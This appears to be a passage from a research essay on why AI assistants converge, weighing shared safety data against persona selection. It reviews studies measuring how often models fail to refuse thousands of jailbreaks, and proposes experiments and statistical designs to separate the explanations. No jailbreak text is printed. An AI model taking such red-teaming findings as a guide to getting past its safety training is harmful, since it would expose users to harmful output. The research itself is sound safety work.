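This supports persona selection in two ways. A few words that suggest an assistant were enough to narrow the answers, and on doubt and language all three families produced the same image. Liu found that base models rarely repeat themselves, but the same evidence suggests they may seem varied mainly because the prompt doesn't specify what kind of text to write. However, Qwen3's answers became uniform with the least prompting, and Fortier and colleagues suspect that its pretraining text contained more examples of instructions and answers. If so,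 part of the base model's preference could come from earlier assistants.

The time metaphors, by contrast, suggest that post-training can replace one familiar image with another and so make Olmo more like other assistants. The Olmo base model strongly favoured the image of time as a thief, but the sample answers that Fortier and colleagues print from the model after SFT, after DPO and at the end of post-training all describe it as a river. These are single samples, and their prompts differed from those for the base model. Llama's most common image for language likewise changed from a bridge to a map after the researchers fine-tuned it themselves. Base models seem to contain several candidate answers, and the post-training data influence which one becomes most common.

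Refusing a harmful request resembles the river more than the sandwich. The base models that Kissane and colleagues tested already refused about half of the harmful requests, so a modest number of examples could be enough to bring out refusals. Safety datasets also repeat refusals far more often than Fortier and colleagues repeated the sandwich. Even the smaller set of 1,000 safety answers that Hsiung and colleagues used made up almost 2% of the training data. With that much repetition, fine-tuning might have taught the models to refuse even if pretraining had not prepared them to. Repetition is even more likely to explain a fixed phrase such as "I can't assist with that request".

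## How an experiment could separate the two explanations

Earlier crossed experiments measured style, opinions, cognitive biases and reward scores, while a more recent one measured refusals. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested assistants with a billion parameters on 3,212 jailbreaks, which are prompts that wrap a harmful request in text meant to get past a model's safety training. They sampled 20 answers to each prompt and recorded how often each model failed to refuse. They correlated these rates between pairs of models, correcting for the noise from sampling only 20 answers.

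Part of the study used three base models pretrained on the same corpus, differing only in random seed. All three went through the same post-training. Chang and colleagues then repeated the post-training on all three models, but replaced the 110,800 safety examples among the 866,138 SFT examples with the same number from other public collections.

| Pretraining run | Safety data | Average correlation |
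|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0.985 |
| Different | Same | 0.814 |
| Same | Different | 0.558 |
| Different | Different | 0.470 |

Changing the safety data lowered the correlation by 0.43, and changing the pretraining run lowered it by 0.17. Even models pretrained on different corpora correlated at 0.779 when they shared safety data. This favours the shared-data explanation of which jailbreaks work. But the corpora were all mostly web text, and some were mixtures of others, so they probably differ less than Meta's and Google's do.

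Models that shared neither a run nor safety data still had a correlation of 0.470. This may be because they shared the same pretraining corpus, the same DPO data and the same 755,338 other SFT examples, and because some prompts are harder than others for any model. Chang and colleagues estimated the effect of prompt difficulty on 1,212 prompts that combined 300 harmful requests with 91 jailbreak templates. When they subtracted the strength of each template and the difficulty of each request, the average correlation between models with different corpora fell from 0.741 to 0.365.

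Jailbreaks mostly test behaviour that models learn from safety data. Agreement on that behaviour cannot show which explanation is right, as the example of the invented models A and B showed, so a better test needs requests that the safety data don't cover.

### Building the test

An experimenter first needs several base models from different families, such as Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Olmo, because the persona-selection explanation is meant to apply to base models in general and any two could agree by luck. Before any fine-tuning, the experimenter should prompt each base model to write as a careful assistant and record how it handles the test requests.

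The experiment also needs at least two safety datasets with different authors, rules and teacher models. For example, dataset X might contain refusals that paid writers composed under one company's guidelines, and dataset Y refusals that an open model generated under guidelines from another source. Two public datasets with different names may not be independent, because both can contain answers from the same older assistant.

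The datasets should also match in size. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out that a larger dataset usually means more training steps, which could account for a difference that seems to come from the content. Itzhak and colleagues avoided this by cutting Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, about the size of Tulu-2. Chang and colleagues matched the number of refusals of harmful requests too, with 52,123 in each version. Their match was imperfect, since the original data also contained 10,087 refusals of harmless requests and the replacement contained none.

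Both datasets must leave out the same kind of request, for example help with defaming someone. Chang and colleagues dropped test prompts that shared eight-token sequences with the training data. This check finds copies but misses reworded requests, so the experimenter would also have to search by meaning. The search has to cover every stage of training. After Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples in SFT, 4.35% of the DPO examples still matched prompts they had removed.

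The experimenter then trains every base model on every dataset, several times with different random seeds, and measures two groups of outcomes. The trained outcomes, such as refusals of requests that both datasets cover, show whether the training worked. The untrained outcomes include refusals of the kind of request left out of the training data, and behaviour that has little to do with refusing, such as whether an assistant reports a faked expense claim. Answers are easier to compare across model families than next-token probabilities, because each family splits text into tokens differently.

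An automatic judge of which answers count as refusals can be badly wrong. The judge model in Chang and colleagues' study put the average rate of non-refusal at 52.8%, but a check against human labels lowered the estimate to 27.8%. An error of 25 points would matter mainly if it varied between models. It could vary here because datasets X and Y teach different wordings, and a judge that recognises one wording better than the other would create a false difference between models trained on X and models trained on Y. People should therefore label a sample of answers from every combination of base model and dataset.

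Finally, the experimenter should write down what each explanation predicts before training anything, as Chang and colleagues did for their main tests. This would answer the complaint that a supporter of persona selection can explain any result afterwards.

### Three invented results

Suppose the experiment trains each of two base models, P and Q, separately on two datasets, X and Y, neither of which contains a request for defamation. PX is model P trained on dataset X, and so on. The table gives three invented results, as percentages of defamation requests refused.

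| Result | PX | PY | QX | QY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The data matter | 70 | 45 | 68 | 43 |
| The base model matters | 70 | 66 | 50 | 46 |
| Neither matters | 68 | 67 | 66 | 67 |

To find the effect of the data, one averages over the base models and compares the datasets:

effect of data = (PX + QX)/2 − (PY + QY)/2

To find the effect of the base model, one averages over the datasets instead:

effect of base model = (PX + PY)/2 − (QX + QY)/2

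| Result | Effect of data | Effect of base model |
|---|---|---|
| The data matter | 69 − 44 = 25 | 57.5 − 55.5 = 2 |
| The base model matters | 60 − 56 = 4 | 68 − 48 = 20 |
| Neither matters | 67 − 67 = 0 | 67.5 − 66.5 = 1 |

If the data matter, two companies that both train on X will get similar assistants, and a company that trains on Y will get a different one. This would support the shared-data explanation even though neither dataset mentions defamation. Perhaps X has a stricter tone, which carries over to new subjects. A supporter of persona selection could reply that X and Y selected different characters. That may describe each model well, but the two assistants trained on X would still be alike because they shared that data.

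If the base model matters, something from pretraining has lasted through fine-tuning. But that influence makes the assistants differ, so it cannot explain why assistants from different companies are alike.

If the models converge through a common persona, neither the base model nor the dataset should matter. Training on either X or Y would favour a careful character, and that character would treat defamation the same way in P and in Q. PX and QY would then agree even though they share neither a base model nor a dataset.

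The averages can hide large differences. Rates of 70, 45, 45 and 70 would make both effects zero, although PX and PY differ by 25 points. One should therefore also calculate

(PX − PY) − (QX − QY)

which shows whether the datasets affect the two base models differently. It is 50 for these rates, but only 1 − (−1) = 2 for the invented result in which neither matters.

Differences of a few points may be noise. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, a model's average rate varied across post-training seeds with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports similar figures for larger models, 0.5 to 2.5 points over three seeds of Mistral-7B and a Llama model. With a standard deviation of 2.1 and three seeds for each combination, the estimated effect of the data would have a standard error of 2.1/√3, or 1.2 points, and a 95% interval of about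 ±2.4 points. An estimate of 0 would then rule out a large effect, but not an effect of 2 points.

The effect of the base model is harder to judge. Chang and colleagues found that repeating pretraining on the same corpus with another seed adds a standard deviation of 2.7 points, so two such runs would typically differ by √2 × 2.7, or 3.8 points. A 2-point gap between P and Q is therefore no larger than we would expect from retraining P, but a 20-point gap is far larger.

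### A second recipe, and data without refusals

A shared recipe could also produce the result in which neither matters. All four models went through the same stages with the same settings. If that procedure pushes any model towards caution, all four could end up refusing about 67% of the time. Repeating the experiment with a second recipe would test this. If all four rates fall to about 40%, the recipe determined the refusal rate. If they stay near 67%, the recipe is probably not the reason the models agree.

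*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI paper, shows that a developer can change the safety training alone. It compares two versions of a model with the same architecture, pretraining corpus and other post-training, one trained to refuse and the other to give the most useful answer that is still safe. This change would be a poor control because the two methods reward different answers and may therefore suggest different characters. A better control would keep the preferred answers the same and change only the method, for example by using them for SFT in one recipe and for DPO in the other.

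The other control is to fine-tune P and Q on ordinary helpful conversations with every refusal removed. If the models still refused about 67% of the defamation requests, the refusals in X and Y could not be the reason. The models would have to have learned to refuse in pretraining, as a trait of the helpful character that the conversations selected, and this would be strong evidence for persona selection.

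A sharp fall would be less informative. It would show that the models need examples of refusing, but that is compatible with persona selection, because ordinary conversations may favour an obliging character as much as a careful one. Hsiung and colleagues' results suggest that the rate would fall, since their Llama 2 model became much safer once the data included safety answers.

### Removing a dataset and retraining

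Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 have different base models, but both were trained on WildGuard data during SFT. Researchers could remove WildGuard from Olmo 3's published training data, retrain the model, and compare it with Tülu 3 again. If shared data explains the similarity, the retrained model should behave less like Tülu 3, especially on the kinds of request that WildGuard covers. If persona selection explains it, the two should remain about as alike as before, because the rest of the safety data still favours the same careful character.

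The experiment has to compare Olmo with Tülu 3, because a change in Olmo's refusal rate alone would only show that the dataset had some effect. Chang and colleagues ran an experiment close to this test, but they replaced the safety data instead of removing them, and compared their models with one another.

Finding no change after removing one dataset wouldn't rule out shared data as the explanation, because other datasets may teach the same behavior. Researchers should therefore also remove datasets in combination. Replacing the answers is also worth trying, because it had a much larger effect than dropping the prompts in Google DeepMind's experiments. Since removing data also shortens training, researchers should add ordinary examples in its place.

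### Odd phrases as evidence of copying

Odd features that models' refusals have in common can be evidence of shared training data or recipes. Scholars use shared errors in a similar way to work out which manuscripts descend from which. Two copies can both have the correct text for many reasons, but if both contain the same strange mistake, one was probably copied from the other or both came from the same source. Likewise, models may all decline to explain how to make a bomb because refusing is sensible, but that wouldn't explain why they all use the same peculiar phrase.

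A shared feature is stronger evidence of copying when it is less likely to appear without copying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an odd phrase appears in 60% of models that trained on a certain text and in 1% of models that did not. Finding the phrase in a model makes the odds that it trained on the text 60 times higher. If an ordinary phrase appears in 90% of models that trained on the text and 60% of those that did not, finding it makes the odds only 1.5 times higher.

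*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) applied a similar idea to wrong answers and sorted 37 models into a family tree by the mistakes they shared. On 160 multiple-choice questions, all 37 models were wrong. If they had picked wrong answers at random, about 23% of them would have agreed on the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%, depending on the question. Some questions evidently mislead every model, much as several scribes may each skip a line that begins with the same word as the next, so these shared errors are poor evidence of copying.

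A very close match is much harder to explain that way. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public link between the two models. The match suggests a common origin, though it does not show whether the models share data, weights or something else.

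The shared-data explanation predicts that an odd phrase will appear in models whose training text contained it, and will spread in the order in which the models and datasets came out. Persona selection gives no reason to expect the phrase unless it was already part of the character in pretraining. Researchers can test this by inventing a refusal phrase and adding it to only one dataset. They should add many copies, since models adopted the implausible metaphor that Fortier and colleagues planted only when it was repeated.

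Shared habits can also come from a shared base model. Using 50 random jailbreak prompts, Chang and colleagues could tell which of 75 pretraining runs a model came from 98% of the time, based on which jailbreaks worked. When the model had trained on different safety data, they identified the run only 14% of the time with 50 prompts, but with all 3,211 usable prompts they still identified it for each of 12 models. A search for copied training data should therefore compare models with different base models. If a phrase was already common in ChatGPT's answers, it could also have come from assistant transcripts in the pretraining text.

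### The same answers from a different kind of speaker

If post-training selects a character, the effect of training on an answer should depend on what the answer implies about its author as well as on its wording. Experiments with inoculation prompting have tested this for bad behaviour, and researchers could adapt them to refusals.

Suppose the training answer to every harmful request is "I can't assist with that request." In one version of the data, researchers instruct the assistant to decline everything in the conversation, whatever it thinks of the request. Even a careless character would then decline, so the answer is weak evidence that the assistant is careful. In the other version, they only specify that the assistant should use this sentence if it decides to decline, so a refusal still suggests a careful character. After training, the researchers remove both instructions and test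 for other traits of a careful character, such as admitting mistakes or warning a user about an unrelated risk.

Persona selection predicts that these traits will grow more in the version where the assistant chose to decline. If models only learn to reproduce answers, the traits should not differ between the versions.

Tan and colleagues' work suggests that a model changes less when the training answer is already probable. This could distort the comparison, so the two instructions should make the answer about equally probable. To use invented numbers, a model ordered to decline might always decline but use the training answer's exact wording half the time, while a model given a choice might decline half the time and always use that wording when it does. The answer would then have a probability of 0.5 in both cases.

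Even then, refusal rates would be a misleading outcome. Training mostly strengthens the decision to decline when the model had a choice, but mostly strengthens the wording of the refusal when the model was ordered to decline. The model that had a choice could therefore refuse more often afterwards without having taken on any character, so the test has to measure other traits.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports a related experiment that varied the training answers themselves. It trained models on statements of refusal alone, on the reasons for refusing alone, or on both. Models trained on reasons alone wrongly refused fewer harmless requests, with either 256 or 2,048 safety examples. The way refusals are phrased in training can therefore affect how a model handles harmless requests, but this effect could come from the wording itself as easily as from the character it suggests.

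### Base models from before ChatGPT

Base models trained only on text from before late 2022 cannot have learned the assistant character from ChatGPT. If, after the same fine-tuning, they behave like newer models in ways the fine-tuning did not train, the character must come from older text, most of it about people. If ChatGPT transcripts make newer models alike, the older models should behave less like them. The fine-tuning data must also contain no AI-written text, or the older models will learn from later assistants.

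Several suitable models exist:

| Model | Parameters | Latest pretraining text |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1 to 6.9 billion in the sizes dated | September 2020 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | September 2020 |
| TiMaGPT | GPT-2 small size | A year from 2011 to 2022, by version |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | A year from 1913 to 1946, by version |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | Before 1913 |

The dates for Pythia and GPT-NeoX come from *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), and the details of TiMaGPT and Ranke from *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models of historical Polish. GPT-NeoX-20B looks best for a first test, because it is the largest and was trained on modern text.

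TypewriterLM would allow a stricter test. Text from before 1913 contains a few artificial beings, such as Frankenstein's creature, but no computers or chatbots, so any careful character in it is almost certainly human. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) also restricted the answers in the model's instruction data to vocabulary from historical sources. If a modern assistant wrote such answers, however, they could still reflect its manner despite the old vocabulary. The test requests would have to make sense to someone in 1913, so they could involve poison or blackmail but not computer viruses.

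Older models are also weaker, which could produce differences unrelated to ChatGPT. A series of models from one developer would reduce this problem. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year up to 2024. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series with a base model and an instruction-tuned model for each cutoff. Researchers could give base models with cutoffs before and after 2022 the same fine-tuning and compare them.

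Each ChronoGPT version continues training from the previous year's version, so later versions have had more training as well as newer text. Researchers should therefore check whether assistant-like behaviour increases by more than the usual yearly change once transcripts become common.

Wrong publication dates can also let later text into a corpus, as *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) warns. The paper tests for this with questions about who won US presidential elections. The 1999 version of the model named the 1992 winner correctly and got all five later elections wrong. For this experiment, one could also check whether a supposedly older model completes phrases such as "As an AI language model".

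### What released models alone can show

Few groups can afford to train dozens of models, but anyone can compare those that developers have released. For every pair of models i and j, one could measure how similar their behaviour is and fit

similarity(i, j) = a + b × overlap(i, j) + c × same base(i, j) + d × ability(i, j) + error

Here overlap is the share of post-training data that the two models have in common, same base is 1 if they share a base model and 0 otherwise, and ability measures how capable both are. A large b would support the shared-data explanation. If ability is measured from its average, the constant a is the similarity of two models of average ability that share neither data nor a base model. Persona selection predicts that a will be high, but it would also be high if the models shared training recipes or if some requests were plainly worse than others.

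Kim and colleagues ran a regression of this kind on mistakes in multiple-choice tests. Among 349 open models, pairs gave the same answer to 42% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with 13% by chance. A shared developer added 6.6 percentage points, and a shared base architecture added 7.6. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even across companies and architectures, so a regression that left out ability could attribute its effect to shared data. The developer effect does not separate the two explanations, because one company's models usually share pretraining data, post-training data and a recipe.

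The hardest part would be measuring overlap. Documentation is enough for some open models. For others, researchers could extract training examples with the method in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, but this gives only a lower bound on overlap. Random errors in measured overlap make b look smaller than it is. If models built on the same base model also tend to share hidden data, part of the data's effect will appear in c instead.

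The most informative pairs of models share either a dataset or a base model, but not both. Researchers should count these pairs before fitting a regression. If nearly every model that used a certain dataset was also built on Llama, no regression can separate the two influences.

Pairs of models are not independent cases. Kim and colleagues' 349 models form 60,726 pairs, but each model appears in 348 of them, so one unusual model affects hundreds of comparisons. In Chang and colleagues' results, 925 of the 10,800 pairs of models with different corpora had a correlation below 0.70, and 735 of those 925 included one of the six models trained on a single corpus. Counting all 925 as separate pieces of evidence would greatly overstate the certainty of the result.

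One solution is to shuffle whole models instead of pairs. The researcher keeps the similarities fixed, randomly reassigns the training datasets among models with the same base model, and recalculates b. After several thousand shuffles, the share with a b at least as large as the real one shows how easily chance could have produced it. This works only if each base model has enough models built on it to allow many different shuffles. Developers also chose their training data, perhaps to get the behavior they wanted, so a study of released models can find a pattern but cannot establish its cause the way a crossed experiment can.

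### Predictions, sample sizes and costs

| Test | Shared data or recipes predict | A common persona predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed experiment, untrained requests | Models with the same dataset agree, and others differ | All combinations agree |
| Second recipe | All rates change together if the recipe is the cause | Rates stay about the same |
| Fine-tuning without refusals | Models refuse much less | Models may still refuse, if helpful characters do |
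| Removing a dataset that two models share | The two become less alike | The two stay about as alike |
| Odd refusal phrases | Phrases follow the training text | Phrases appear only where pretraining favoured them |
| Same answers, different implied speaker | Other careful traits do not differ | Other careful traits grow more when refusing was a choice |
| Base models from before ChatGPT | Older models agree less with newer ones, if transcripts are the cause | Older and newer models agree |
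| Regression on released models | Similarity rises with data overlap | Similarity is high even without overlap |

More base models improve the estimates more than extra seeds do. For the average rate of non-refusal on one corpus, Chang and colleagues calculated the standard error as

√(σ_B²/n + σ_P²/(nm))

where σ_B is the standard deviation between pretraining runs, σ_P is the standard deviation between post-training seeds, n is the number of base models, and m is the number of seeds for each. One base model with one seed gives an error of 3.4 points. Four seeds lower it only to 2.9, but three base models with one seed each lower it to 2.0. Reaching 1 point would take 12 base models with one seed each. These figures apply to pretraining runs on the same corpus. Different families probably vary more, and a claim about families in general would need more of them.

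The experiment also needs enough prompts to keep sampling noise low. Sampling added only 0.15 points of noise in Chang and colleagues' study, because each model gave about 64,000 answers. With 200 prompts and one answer to each, a refusal rate of 67% would have a standard error of √(0.67 × 0.33/200), or 3.3 points, which is too large for an experiment that has to show there is no difference.

Chang and colleagues took about 30 hours to post-train one of their billion-parameter models on a single H200, an NVIDIA data-centre chip, and about two more to generate and judge its answers. At that rate, an experiment with six base models, four datasets and three seeds would produce 72 models and take about 2,300 H200-hours, compared with the 11,400 they used in all. However, Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with insecure code suggest that models of this size may be too small to show some behaviours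 they were not trained on.

Larger models take more compute to post-train, but experimenters can skip pretraining by starting from released base models. Chang and colleagues needed about 745 H200-hours to pretrain a billion-parameter model once, 25 times as many as to post-train it. They cite another group that pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models, using about 15,000 GPU-hours for each on the older A100 chip.
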